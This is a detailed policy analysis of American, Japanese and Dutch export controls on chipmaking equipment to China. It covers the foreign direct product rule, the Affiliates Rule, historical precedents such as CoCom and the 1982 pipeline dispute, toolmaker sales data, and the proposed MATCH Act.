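The October 2022 controls on China added versions of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips and supercomputers, and widened the version for firms on the Entity List. Because nearly all advanced AI chips come from factories that use American tools, the chip version could apply to a chip designed by a company with no American connection. BIS also restricted how American citizens and residents could help advanced chip plants in China, though it later exempted those working for companies from partner countries.

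In October 2023 BIS extended its controls to more kinds of chipmaking tools and required licences to export advanced chips to many countries besides China. It also removed the 25% allowance for American content in some older immersion lithography machines. Such a machine now fell under US rules if it contained any controlled American content and the buyer meant to use it to make advanced processors, unless the exporting country had put the machine on its own control list. Japan had done so in July 2023, and the Netherlands followed in September 2024, according to BIS. The exception gave partner governments a reason to adopt their own licence rules, because they would then decide on these exports themselves.

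BIS still found Chinese firms buying foreign tools that depended on American technology. In December 2024 it added two more versions of the rule:

- One covers the most important tools, including EUV machines and the more precise immersion machines, when they go to China or another country under a US arms embargo.
- The other covers a wider range of tools when they go to firms with a "Footnote 5" mark on the Entity List, which BIS gives to companies it links to advanced chipmaking in China.

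The law firm Squire Patton Boggs counted 140 additions to the Entity List in the same package, and 14 changes to existing entries. By August 2026 the Footnote 5 version also applied to any plant in the embargoed countries that makes advanced processors or DRAM, whether or not its owner is on the list. BIS tells sellers to be suspicious of any plant physically connected to an advanced one, to stop buyers from evading the rule by ordering tools for an ordinary building next door.

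The December 2024 package also affects servicing. Some equipment needs a software key to run, and BIS clarified that supplying or renewing a key requires the same permission as supplying the equipment. If BIS introduces a licence requirement after the sale, later keys need a licence too.

The consultancy Timewell (2026) counts 11 versions of the rule as of October 2026. One covers the trained parameters of AI models and is part of a 2025 regulation that BIS has said it will not enforce.

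### The exemption for partner states

BIS exempted some firms from the December 2024 tool rules. A firm in a listed partner state can ship the most important tools without a US licence, provided that neither the firm nor its ultimate parent is headquartered in China or another embargoed country. The list includes Japan and the Netherlands but not South Korea or Taiwan. Firms in other countries can qualify if their government adopts equivalent controls. BIS explained the exemption by saying that the listed governments belong to multilateral export-control groups and have the legal power to control important tools themselves.

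The exemption removes the need for a licence, but the machine remains under American jurisdiction. BIS could therefore require licences for Dutch machines by taking the Netherlands off the list, without a new legal theory or an act of Congress. Dutch and Japanese officials know this when they negotiate with Washington.

### A machine from Veldhoven

Suppose ASML sells one of its more precise immersion machines for €80 million to a Chinese chipmaker that is not on the Entity List. It contains €12 million of American parts that would need a licence for China, one of them a controlled chip made in the United States. (The prices are invented, but the tests are real.)

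The machine is not of US origin and does not pass through the United States. Its American content is €12 million out of €80 million, or 15%, so it also passes the ordinary *de minimis* test. ASML could use up to €20 million of such parts without exceeding the limit. If the same machine were going to Iran, 15% would be over the limit.

But the December 2024 rules set the allowance at zero for this kind of machine when it contains a controlled American chip. The machine also falls under the foreign direct product rule for tools, since it contains chips that BIS presumes someone made with American equipment. The outcome then depends on the exemption:

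| Test | Without the exemption | With the exemption |
|---|---|---|
| US origin or transit | Not subject | Not subject |
| Ordinary 25% limit | Not subject | Not subject |
| Zero limit for tools with an American chip | Subject, US licence needed | Zero limit does not apply |
| Foreign direct product rule for tools | Subject, US licence needed | Subject, no US licence needed |

ASML would still need a Dutch licence in both cases. Removing every American part would not take its machine outside US rules as long as the machine contained a chip from a factory with American equipment. The main difference between the two tests is that a company can redesign a machine to meet a limit on American content, but it can hardly build a lithography machine without chips.

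For an older immersion machine going to a Footnote 5 firm, the place of dispatch matters too. BIS classifies immersion machines by how accurately they align one layer with the next, and puts those accurate to between 1.5 and 2.4 nanometres in the wider group of tools. Under the December 2024 rule, ASML needed no US licence to send one of these machines to such a firm from Veldhoven, but it did need one to send the same machine from Singapore or to transfer it from another Chinese customer. An American-made spare part stays subject to US rules even when it ships from Veldhoven, so the exemption protects sales of new Dutch machines much better than it protects their maintenance.

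### Affiliates of listed companies

In September 2025 BIS issued the Affiliates Rule to stop firms on the Entity List from buying through unlisted subsidiaries. The rule automatically extends the restrictions on listed firms to any foreign company in which one or more of them together own at least 50%, directly or indirectly (BIS, 2025).

The calculation starts again at each level of ownership. Kharon, which sells data on sanctions risks, gives the example of two listed firms that hold 35% and 15% of company C. Together they reach 50%, so C is restricted. If C holds 50% of company D, then D is also restricted, although the listed firms' combined interest in D is only 25%. The rule does not extend upwards to a listed firm's parent, and it does not cover a company that a listed firm controls with a stake below 50%. An exporter who knows that a listed firm has a stake in a company but cannot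 find out how large it is would need a licence.

The Affiliates Rule was in force for about six weeks. After President Trump met President Xi in South Korea, China suspended its new restrictions on rare earths, and the United States suspended the rule for a year from 10 November 2025, according to Blank Rome's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" for One Year, Effective November 10*. Shortly before the year was up, BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended the suspension to 10 January 2027. On the day the extension was published, China announced that it would suspend its own export controls on 16 American entities for another two months, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026).

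The rule is not in force in December 2026, and it will return in January unless BIS extends the suspension again. Selling to a company that acts as a front for a listed firm is still risky, because BIS regards that as a probable violation even without the rule. The two suspensions also make the rule look like something to bargain with. BIS had justified it as closing a national security gap, which has now been open again for over a year.

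### Samsung's and SK Hynix's plants in China

South Korea's two big memory makers own factories in China that depend on American tools. Samsung makes flash memory, used for storage, in Xi'an, and SK Hynix makes DRAM in Wuxi and flash in Dalian. The October 2022 rules would have required individual licences to send tools to these factories, so BIS first gave the companies a temporary waiver. In October 2023 it replaced the waiver with a standing permission called validated end-user status (BIS, *Commerce Issues Rule to Strengthen National Security Partnership*, 2023).

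Two years later the next administration called that permission a loophole. BIS announced in *Department of Commerce Closes Export Controls Loophole for Foreign-Owned Semiconductor Fabs* (2025) that the companies would need licences, and the permission ended on 31 December 2025. US officials said they intended to let the existing plants keep operating but not expand or upgrade. The companies then received annual licences for 2026, according to The Standard's *US approves Samsung SK Hynix chipmaking tool shipments to China for 2026*.

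권 (2026), in *美, 中 공장 규제·현지 투자 압박⋯삼성·SK 깊어지는 고민[종합]*, reports that the licences for 2027 had not arrived by 9 December 2026. The day before, the House Armed Services Committee had published a defence bill containing the MATCH Act, which would press partner states to match American tool controls. According to 홍 (2026), in *美, 對中 반도체 규제 강화...삼성·SK 中공장은 예외*, the bill leaves out foreign companies' plants in China. The Korean plants would therefore avoid a new restriction but still need the annual licences.

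Annual licensing lets Washington influence companies' investment plans, though not always with the result it wants. SK Hynix sought tools to expand its Dalian plant, arguing that the extra output would help pay for new memory plants in New York, but US officials held up approval, according to AsiaOne's *SK Hynix's New York chip plans hit snag over US restrictions* (2026). In December, Reuters reported that SK Hynix's subsidiary Solidigm had dropped the $45 billion New York plan. Solidigm says only that it has not made a decision. If Reuters is right, a measure to limit chipmaking in China has led to the loss of two planned US factories. Either way, the effect on AI compute is small, because these plants would have made flash memory, not the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need.

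### The legal objections and the American reply

International law generally allows a state to regulate what happens on its territory and what its nationals do abroad. It also allows some regulation of foreign conduct that threatens a state's security or has serious effects inside its borders, though states disagree about how far this goes. Critics of the foreign direct product rule say that a Dutch company's sale of a Dutch machine to a Chinese buyer has no such link with the United States. They argue that the company paid for any American technology it used and that its own government permits the sale. China has also objected under trade law. It brought a complaint about the October 2022 controls to the World Trade Organization (WTO) that December, and the United States replied that the WTO is not the right place to decide questions of national security.

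The American case rests partly on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which directs the government to restrict items that could strengthen a hostile military. The act settles the legality of the controls under American law but not under international law. The broader argument is that the United States is attaching conditions to its technology, and that foreign firms can avoid those conditions by not using it. BIS argued in 2024 that the new rules only subject foreign-made tools to limits that already applied to the same tools when they came from the United States.

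This argument is reasonable for a laser that ASML bought from California under a contract that mentioned re-export rules. It is much weaker for a machine whose only American link is one chip, made in Taiwan on American equipment. The machine's builders may never have agreed to any condition, and to avoid American technology they would have to find a chip factory that uses none.

### The pipeline dispute of 1982

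The Siberian pipeline sanctions of 1982 are the strongest counterexample to the view that American jurisdiction is enough to control equipment made abroad. In the early 1980s, West European firms were supplying equipment for a pipeline to bring Siberian gas to Western Europe. After Poland's communist government declared martial law in December 1981, President Reagan banned American exports of oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union. In June 1982 he extended the ban to foreign subsidiaries of American companies and to foreign firms that made equipment under American licences. Several of these foreign firms were building turbines with General Electric technology under contracts they had already signed.

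The European Community protested that goods and technology have no nationality, so a state cannot claim authority over people abroad merely because they use them. France ordered Dresser France, the subsidiary of a Texan company, to deliver its compressors. Britain forbade companies such as John Brown to comply with the ban, using a 1980 law passed to protect British firms from foreign trade rules. Washington then denied American oil and gas technology to firms that delivered.

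In September 1982 the district court in The Hague also ruled on the ban, ordering Sensor Nederland, which had an American parent, to deliver seismic equipment bound for the Soviet Union that it had refused to deliver. The court found that none of the usual grounds for jurisdiction justified applying the American rule to a Dutch company. In November Reagan lifted the sanctions, saying that the allies had agreed on a common approach to trade with the Soviet bloc. France denied having agreed to anything. The pipeline was eventually completed and delivered gas.

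The dispute shows that partner governments can defeat an extraterritorial control if they are willing to order their own firms to break it. But ASML would be harder to protect than the turbine makers were. A French company, Alsthom-Atlantique, had a licence to make General Electric's rotors, so Europe could produce the critical part. ASML depends on light sources from California, and a Dutch court order could not secure their supply. The politics also differ. European governments wanted the pipeline, but the Dutch government accepts that some machines should not go to China.

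### What the EU Blocking Statute can do

The EU adopted its Blocking Statute in 1996 to counter the extraterritorial reach of American sanctions on Cuba, Iran and Libya. The statute forbids EU firms to comply with the foreign laws listed in its annex. Courts in the EU may not enforce foreign judgments based on those laws, and a firm that suffers losses because of them can sue whoever caused the losses. A firm that would suffer serious harm by disobeying a listed law can ask the European Commission for permission to comply with it.

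The statute's annex does not include the American chip rules, so at present the statute neither requires ASML to resist them nor offers it any protection. The Commission could propose adding them without a new law, though the European Parliament and the member states could object.

Experience with Iran suggests that this would achieve little. The EU updated the annex in 2018, when the United States restored its sanctions, but large European companies still left Iran because the American market was worth far more to them. In Bank Melli Iran v Telekom Deutschland (2021), the EU's Court of Justice held that a firm may normally end a contract without giving a reason. But if the evidence suggests that the firm did so to obey a listed American law, the firm must prove otherwise. If it cannot, a court must still consider whether keeping the contract in force would do the firm disproportionate harm.

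The statute can therefore make it legally difficult for a European firm to follow US export rules, but it cannot make an American supplier ship a light source or stop BIS from cutting off a firm that breaks those rules. If the EU listed the chip rules under the statute, ASML could face penalties in Europe for obeying them and lose access to American parts for disobeying them. The statute would also be irrelevant whenever the Netherlands itself refused the licence, since ASML would then be obeying Dutch law.

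## How the US, Japan and the Netherlands aligned their controls by agreement

Most of these legal disputes disappear when the Dutch or Japanese government restricts an export under its own law. In alignment by agreement, several governments agree on what to control, and each then adopts the controls nationally. A research paper for the US Congress, *Export Controls—International Coordination* (Casey, 2023), gives two reasons for doing this. A buyer refused everywhere cannot simply switch suppliers, and exporters who give up a sale do not lose it to a foreign competitor.

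None of the export control agreements the United States has joined since 1949 was legally binding. In practice, they have differed most in whether one government could stop another's sale.

### CoCom and its veto

The strictest system was the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), which the United States and eight West European countries set up in January 1950 to restrict trade with the Soviet bloc. It grew to 17 members, including Japan. The members had no treaty, kept the committee's existence secret until 1953 and never published its lists of restricted goods. The secrecy helped governments that would have faced opposition at home, and it made Soviet retaliation less likely.

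A member that wanted to sell the most sensitive goods to a communist country needed the consent of every other member, so each had a veto. A "no-undercut" rule also barred members from licensing a sale that another member had refused. The United States' partners noticed that it asked for more exceptions than anyone else and also vetoed the most. But the meetings were useful to every member because governments learned what the others were refusing to sell, so they could give up a sale without worrying that another member would quietly make it.

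American officials often wanted a near-total embargo. CoCom's European members depended more on trade with the East, and from the mid-1950s they got its control lists cut back, mostly to goods with clear military uses. After the Soviet Union collapsed they saw little reason to continue, and CoCom closed on 31 March 1994.

### Why the Wassenaar Arrangement stalled

The Wassenaar Arrangement, which began work in 1996, covers conventional arms and dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. According to the WTO, it has 42 participating states, including Russia. They agree on a control list by consensus, but each decides for itself whether to license a sale. A government that wants to make a sale another member has refused must consult that member first, but may then go ahead. Casey recounts that a US Senate committee called Wassenaar "the least effective" of the multilateral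 regimes in 2001.

The Wassenaar Arrangement adds items to its control list by consensus, so Russia, as a member, can block any addition. SWP, a German foreign policy institute, describes the arrangement as frozen because of Russia's actions. In January 2024, American and EU officials discussed excluding Russia or carrying on without it, according to WorldECR's *US, allies explore Russia's exclusion from Wassenaar export control regime* (2024).

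Even if Russia were not a member, Wassenaar would be poorly suited to denying AI compute to China. Its founding documents rule out targeting any state or impeding "bona fide civil transactions", and most Chinese chip factories are commercial businesses. CSIS's *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy* describes how some members began to adopt controls outside the arrangement during 2024. That September, BIS introduced a framework for controls agreed among small groups of countries, which waives US licence requirements for some exports to countries with matching rules.

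### The 2023 understanding and Japan's list

The US controls of October 2022 left Japanese and Dutch toolmakers free to sell to many customers that American firms had lost. In January 2023, after months of American lobbying, Japan and the Netherlands agreed in principle to adopt similar restrictions. A US official acknowledged the deal within days, but the three governments published no text.

The agreement produced matching national lists of controlled items, which each government writes and can change alone. No committee approves exceptions, and no rule stops one country from undercutting the others' controls. Members of Congress now accuse the allies of falling short of their commitments, but outsiders cannot check what the allies promised without a text of the agreement.

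Japan announced in March 2023 that it would control 23 types of chipmaking tool, used for cleaning, deposition, heat treatment, lithography, etching and testing. About 10 Japanese companies would need licences, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Japan tightens chip gear exports as U.S. seeks to contain China*. The rules took effect on 23 July and apply to all destinations, as CSIS notes, but CNN (2023) reports that the procedures are stricter for about 160 destinations, including China, than for 42 territories whose own controls Japan considers adequate. In early 2025 Japan drafted controls on 21 more items, its third expansion in less than two years, according to Market Access Map, a trade database.

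### The Dutch list

The Dutch controls took effect on 1 September 2023. The regulation, published in the official gazette as *Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (Staatscourant, 2023), covers several deposition tools, the protective films used on EUV masks, and the newer immersion lithography machines. It defines those machines using the optical formula for the smallest printable feature, with the process factor k set at 0.25. A machine needs a licence if the result is 45 nanometres or less and it aligns each layer with the last to within 1.5 nanometres. The formula gives 36 nanometres for an immersion machine and 52 for a dry machine with an aperture of 0.93, so the dry machine falls outside the rule. The EU's common control list also set a limit of 45 nanometres, but it used a factor of 0.35, which gives 50 for the immersion machine and leaves it out. The Netherlands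 could therefore bring immersion lithography under control largely by lowering k.

ASML said that the rule covered its NXT:2000i and later immersion models, and that it expected no material effect on its finances, according to Silicon Semiconductor. The older NXT:1980i aligns layers less accurately and was not covered, although it can also make 7-nanometre chips. *Selling the Forges of the Future*, an October 2025 report by the US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, found that Chinese orders for the NXT:1980i nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024, while orders for two of the newer models fell to zero. The committee obtained sales data from the world's five largest toolmakers.

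The Netherlands closed this gap in September 2024. The Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp* (2024) added machines accurate to between 1.5 and 2.4 nanometres, on the grounds that they too could help make chips for advanced military uses. The Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp* (2025) amended the controls again, adding measurement, inspection and cleaning tools and more deposition tools from 1 April 2025. This amendment also covers equipment that raises the output of a controlled lithography machine by as little as 1%, so the government can stop ASML from upgrading machines already in China.

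The original Dutch list took effect about eleven months after the American controls of October 2022, and its extension to older immersion machines came about eleven months after Washington restricted them. Chinese chipmakers stocked up during both intervals. In October 2024 the committee's two leaders wrote to the Dutch and Japanese governments, saying that controls would lose their effect if updates took a year or more.

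### Who decides in the EU

The EU's 2021 dual-use regulation contains a common list of goods that need an export licence. The European Commission updates the list, mainly to reflect what members of Wassenaar and similar regimes have agreed, but national authorities decide whether to grant each licence.

Article 9 of the regulation lets a member state control goods that are not on the common list, for reasons of public security or human rights. The Netherlands used this power to control exports of its chipmaking tools. ASML applies for a licence through Dutch customs, naming the recipient and the end user, and the trade minister decides. A government that uses Article 9 must notify the Commission and the other member states, and the Commission publishes the national lists.

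Moving a machine from the Netherlands to Germany does not count as an export, so a firm might try to ship it to China from Germany. Article 10 addresses this by letting a member state that has warned the exporter of a security concern require a licence for goods on another member state's published list.

This arrangement gives one national ministry control of a European chokepoint. SWP argues that member states need a common position on how closely to follow the United States. They have made some progress, although licensing remains national. In September 2025 the Commission added some chipmaking and quantum equipment to the common list. That November, the Netherlands withdrew a separate national regulation on dual-use goods and revised its chip tool list again, in the *Regeling van de Staatssecretaris van Buitenlandse Zaken* (Staatscourant, 2025).

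### Where the rules still differ

The three countries have come closest on tools used only for advanced chips. They differ much more on tools that are useful for both advanced and older chips, and on companies that the United States has listed:

| | United States | Japan | Netherlands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | More than three dozen types for advanced chips, controlled for all of China | 23 types from 2023, since extended, for all destinations | Immersion lithography and some deposition, cleaning and measurement tools, for all destinations outside the EU |
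| Listed companies | Licence needed for almost any item under US jurisdiction | Restrictions on some specified tools | Restrictions on some specified tools |
| Components | Some parts controlled for all of China, and almost any American part for a listed company | No blanket control on parts for companies on the US list | Parts specially designed for the tools on the Dutch list |
| Servicing | Americans need a licence to support advanced plants | Generally allowed | Generally allowed, but controlled parts and software need a licence |

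The disagreement over servicing affects machines that China already owns. ChinaTalk reports that ASML and Tokyo Electron still maintain tools in Chinese plants known to make advanced chips, even tools whose sale is now restricted. American toolmakers are not allowed to do this. ASML also has a repair centre in Beijing. It applied in 2023 and 2024 for US licences to send items to its Chinese repair subsidiaries and to two chipmakers linked to Huawei. BIS had approved none of the applications that the House Select Committee on the CCP saw. But most of ASML's shipments leave from the Netherlands and need no US licence because of the exemption for partner states.

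The Dutch list includes specially designed parts and software, so the Dutch government could already hinder much of this servicing by refusing licences. The two countries therefore differ on servicing more in policy than in legal power.

### Why each government wants the other to act first

Backfilling makes it costly to restrict sales alone. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that countries A and B each have one toolmaker, and that each firm sells China 100 similar etching machines a year. If only one country bans sales, the other's firm picks up 80 of the lost orders and China goes without 20 machines. If both ban sales, China goes without all 200. A sale is worth 1 point to the seller's country, and each machine denied to China is worth 0.6 points to both governments. Compared with no ban, the results are:

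| | B keeps selling | B bans sales |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps selling** | A 0, B 0 | A +92, B −88 |
| **A bans sales** | A −88, B +92 | A +20, B +20 |

Both governments prefer a joint ban to no ban, but each does best if only the other bans sales. Once A has banned sales, B would lose 72 points by doing the same. CoCom's no-undercut rule dealt with this problem by ensuring that either both countries sold or neither did.

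The outcome depends on how much each government values denial. B would join A's ban without pressure only if it valued each denied machine at more than 1 point. A would need to value each one at more than 5 points to act without any hope that B would follow. A government that cares much more about denial than its partners do is therefore likely to go first and press them to follow, as the United States did in 2022.

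The example fits etching and deposition, where Tokyo Electron competes directly with Applied Materials and Lam Research. It fits lithography badly because no American company makes lithography machines for chip factories, so ASML has no American competitor whose sales it could take over. When the Netherlands restricts ASML, it bears a cost that no American competitor shares.

### What the toolmakers sold to China

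The five largest toolmakers sold China $38 billion of equipment and services in 2024, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP. This was 66% more than in 2022, even though all three countries had tightened their controls in the meantime. China's share of their revenue rose from about 25% to 39%. That share reached 44% at Tokyo Electron and 36% at both ASML and Applied Materials, according to Caixin Global's *US House Panel Urges Tighter Curbs on Chip Equipment Exports to China* (2025).

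Some of the toolmakers told the committee that customers elsewhere had cut spending in 2023, so they shipped backlogged orders to China instead. This is consistent with the figures, which imply that sales outside China fell from roughly $69 billion in 2022 to $60 billion in 2024. Chinese buyers also had good reason to stockpile before further controls arrived.

As evidence of backfilling, the committee cites equipment sales to companies already on a US restriction list. Sales by the three American toolmakers to these companies fell 56% between 2022 and 2024, to $786 million, while combined sales by ASML and Tokyo Electron more than tripled to $4.21 billion. ASML accounted for $2.98 billion of that total and Tokyo Electron for $1.23 billion.

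Backfilling can explain only part of that rise. The American firms lost about $1 billion in sales, while ASML and Tokyo Electron gained at least $2.8 billion, so diverted American orders account for at most a little over a third of the gain. ASML made 70% of the two firms' sales to listed companies, and it hardly competes with American toolmakers. The American decline is also uncertain, because a footnote in the committee's report describes American sales as roughly steady.

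The difference between American and foreign firms nearly disappears if restricted companies include those that the United States listed later, up to February 2025. Restricted companies then account for 20% of the combined 2024 revenue of Lam and KLA, and 19% of that of ASML and Tokyo Electron. Lam's sales to the companies listed later rose from $1.7 billion in 2023 to $3.7 billion in 2024, while its sales to companies already listed fell by $900 million. The committee suspects that Lam's business moved to substitutes that Washington had not yet listed, but does not allege that anyone broke the law.

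BIS itself also approved 149 of 262 applications from two toolmakers to supply SMIC and its affiliates between 2021 and 2024. The approved sales were probably of older types of equipment.

If Japan and the Netherlands had blocked every sale to companies on the US lists at the time, China's 2024 purchases from the five toolmakers would have been about 11% lower. Most of the money went to buyers that American firms could also supply. The committee therefore wants controls on all of China, covering any tool that can process the 30-centimetre wafers used for advanced chips. This rule would be hard to evade by changing the buyer's name, but it would also affect many factories that make ordinary chips.

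The effect of buying ahead of controls is clearest in lithography. China's share of ASML's immersion machine sales rose from 26% in 2022 to 45% in 2023 and 70% in 2024. China accounted for 36% of ASML's revenue in 2024, but only about 16% of its sales in the first half of 2026. The tighter Dutch control list probably contributed to the fall, as did the end of stockpiling and growing demand from AI chipmakers elsewhere.

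### The Dutch and Japanese reasons for narrower rules

The Dutch government justified its 2023 list by saying that advanced chips can make a crucial contribution to weapons systems, including weapons of mass destruction. It wanted to check who would use the listed tools, and for what, before they left the country. In its Staatscourant notice, which does not mention China, the government called the licence requirement proportionate and noted that it covered only a small part of the affected companies' products.

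Article 9 encourages this narrow approach because it requires a public security or human rights reason for controls. A Dutch minister can readily defend a licence requirement for tools that make military chips, but would find it harder to defend a ban on tools for washing-machine chips, or one meant to preserve an American lead in AI. The committee replies that the same tools often serve both older and advanced production, and that Chinese firms can move them or share their output.

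Japan's trade minister at the time, Yasutoshi Nishimura, said the 2023 controls were not a ban and that Japan had not coordinated them with the United States. According to Asia Financial, he presented the controls as part of Japan's responsibility "as a technological nation" to contribute to international peace and stability. Japan had a commercial reason for restraint, since its toolmakers have no strong domestic chip industry to sell to instead.

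The denial of coordination is hard to believe, coming two months after the agreement in principle, but it gave China less reason to retaliate. American extraterritorial rules can give allies similar cover. Casey quotes Kevin Wolf, a former US export control official, as saying that some allies privately welcome such rules because they lack the legal power or political will to act themselves, while others resent them.

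In November 2026 the Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that his government opposed the extraterritorial reach of the MATCH Act, a US bill that would give allies 150 days to match American controls (Stan 2026, *Dutch minister says US chip curbs bill puts Europe at a disadvantage*). He said the bill went "way too far" and would harm chip industries elsewhere in Europe. But the Netherlands has tightened its own control list several times since 2023, so the dispute is about which government decides as well as what China may buy.

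## The MATCH Act and alignment under threat

The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act, or MATCH Act, would set a deadline for allied countries to match US export controls, which the United States has so far sought through negotiation. If the Netherlands, Japan or another toolmaking country missed the deadline, the Commerce Department would have to apply US controls to that country's machines. The department already has the option of doing so under the foreign direct product rule, by withdrawing the exemption for partner states.

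Senators Pete Ricketts, a Republican, and Andy Kim, a Democrat, announced the MATCH Act on 2 April 2026, and Representative Michael Baumgartner, a Republican, leads the House version. In December it became part of the annual defence bill. Neither chamber had voted on that bill by 9 December, so the act is not law.

### Which tools and companies it covers

*Ricketts, Kim to Introduce MATCH Act* (Office of Senator Pete Ricketts, 2026), the sponsors' announcement, describes two bans on sales and servicing. The first would cover "chokepoint" tools, such as immersion lithography machines, anywhere in China except in plants that American or allied companies control. The second would cover almost anything subject to US export law at the plants of five Chinese companies: Huawei, the foundries SMIC and Hua Hong, and the memory makers CXMT and YMTC.

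Baumgartner's replacement text of 20 April, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), adds a procedure to this outline. Within 90 days of enactment, officials would list the key tools and key plants. A tool would go on the list if no "country of concern" (China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and any others that the State Department designates) makes a comparable one in high volume. Officials would repeat the review every year, so a tool could in principle come off the list once Chinese firms had caught up.

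They could not remove everything, however, because the text also sets a minimum list. That list includes every tool that the United States or an ally already refuses to China by default, BIS's main categories of advanced tools, and a category of older immersion machines. The text omits one of the technical limits that normally define this last category. The omitted limit appears to be the one on alignment accuracy, in which case the act would cover immersion machines of any age.

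Key plants include any in China that make advanced chips, except existing foreign-owned ones. The text also covers SMIC, CXMT and YMTC by referring to a 2022 law that names them. Hua Hong and Huawei no longer appear by name, so their plants would count only if they made advanced chips. But the text adds every Chinese maker of chipmaking tools. A company such as Naura would lose access to foreign parts for its own machines, which could slow the development of Chinese substitutes.

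| | Announcement of 2 April | House text of 20 April |
|---|---|---|
| Time for allies to match | 150 days, with a possible waiver | 240 days, with one extension of up to 60 |
| Companies named | CXMT, Hua Hong, Huawei, SMIC, YMTC | SMIC, CXMT and YMTC, by reference to an earlier law |
| Other plants covered | Subsidiaries and affiliates of the five | All advanced chip plants and all Chinese toolmakers |
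| Servicing | Prohibited | Licence required |
| Duration | Not specified | Five years |

An early version would also have banned sales of cryogenic etching tools to all of China. These tools cool the wafer far below freezing while cutting deep, narrow holes, mainly for flash memory. The House text does not mention them, so the countrywide ban would cover them only if they met its general tests. Dropping them from the text makes little difference to AI compute, which depends much more on processors and high-bandwidth memory.

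The change on servicing matters more. The House text defines servicing broadly, including remote diagnosis, software updates, training and maintenance advice. It requires a licence for this work but does not clearly set a presumption of refusal, as it does for parts going to a key plant. An ASML engineer might therefore get permission to visit SMIC but not to bring a replacement laser chamber.

### What happens when the deadline passes

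Under the House text, American diplomats would start asking allies for matching controls as soon as the act became law, and would report to Congress after 120 days. By day 240, officials would have to certify that every ally that makes key tools had adopted controls with the same practical effect, or give Congress a list of those that had not. The Commerce Secretary could extend the deadline once, for countries already taking "concrete, verifiable steps" to comply.

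For the countries on the list, the Commerce Department would then have to do three things:

- control their exports of key tools to all of China, for example by ending their exemption from US licences or restricting American parts that their toolmakers need
- prohibit their exports to key plants of anything that US rules can be made to cover, including goods with any controlled American content at all
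- require a US licence for servicing at those plants.

BIS would write to the heads of the affected companies to explain the new rules and the penalties. The United States could lift its controls for a country that later adopted matching ones, but would reimpose them within 60 days of a finding that the country had weakened its controls, even if only by granting licences more freely.

If the president signed the act on 20 December 2026, a 150-day deadline would fall in mid-May 2027 and a 240-day one in mid-August, or mid-October with the extension. Companies would have little chance to challenge the resulting rules, because the act would exempt those rules, like other US export controls, from ordinary court review.

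### From the April bill to the defence bill

On 16 June Baumgartner proposed adding the act to the House's defence bill. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) kept the 240 days but made some concessions to allies. American officials would consult them when drawing up the lists, and could keep their certifications to Congress confidential. A partner government could then give way and tighten its controls without Washington announcing it, much as CoCom's secrecy once protected its members.

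By mid-July members of Congress were trying to attach the act and two bills on AI chips to the annual defence bill (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Lawmakers often attach measures to this bill because Congress has passed one every year for more than half a century. Tim Scott, the Senate banking committee's chairman and the last lawmaker whose approval the sponsors needed, agreed on 3 December, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). On 8 December, IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reported that Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, still thought the act was too broad and might slip to the next year.

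The negotiated text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), came out that same day. It runs to more than 4,000 pages and includes the MATCH Act. McGuire, who had endorsed that bill in April, told Reuters that negotiators had softened it. He said it would still require a ban on using American technology in exports of several critical tools that China can buy today (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*). It would also press allies to stop maintaining tools in Chinese chip plants, according to a South China Morning Post report summarised in Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026). Neither account gives a deadline, so the often-quoted 150 days may not be the figure Congress votes on.

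The bill was due before the House Rules Committee on 9 December, with votes in both chambers to follow. It is likely but not certain to pass. The House approved its own defence bill in July by only 216 votes to 212, with most Democrats opposed because of the war in Iran (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*).

The White House's stance is less clear. The administration's AI Action Plan called for pressing allies to match American controls, which is the act's main purpose. But the administration has suspended the Affiliates Rule as part of a truce with China and lets Nvidia sell some H200 chips there. When Trump met Xi in September, Kim and the Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer, both sponsors of the act, held a news conference to press the president over the talks, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). Shepardson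 and Freifeld mention no White House position on the act. If Trump disliked it, he would have to veto the whole defence bill or rely on officials to enforce the act leniently.

### Whether the gap in allied controls matters

Compelling allies to match US export controls makes sense only if the gap in controls matters, if the United States has made a fair attempt to close it through negotiation, if the allies or their companies would comply, and if the gain is worth the damage to relations.

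Supporters of the MATCH Act argue that American companies have given up sales that foreign companies then took. In the statement from the Office of Senator Pete Ricketts, Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation accuses foreign suppliers of free riding, backfilling and being slow to align. In the same statement, McGuire notes that chipmaking equipment is the largest Dutch export to China, the second largest Japanese export and the third largest American export.

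These rankings show how much China buys, but not how much of that it buys because allied rules are looser. The House Select Committee's data suggest that share is fairly small, since blocking allied sales to companies on the US lists would have cut China's 2024 purchases from the five largest toolmakers by only about 11%.

The act would affect many other sales, because it applies to whole countries and tightens both American and allied controls. Its effect on AI compute would come mostly from lithography and servicing, because ASML still supplies and maintains machines that no American company makes. Alignment would achieve much less in etching and deposition, where Chinese tools are nearly good enough.

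### Whether negotiation has had its chance

Supporters can point out that each of the main Dutch restrictions came after about eleven months of delay, and that Chinese chipmakers stocked up in the meantime. They also say the act puts diplomacy first. Jacob Feldgoise of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, says it is prudent to work with allies before imposing extraterritorial controls.

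A deadline could help American negotiators. Dutch officials may doubt that an administration would withdraw their exemption, given how much the dispute would hurt both sides. If Congress had already ordered the withdrawal, the threat would be easier to believe.

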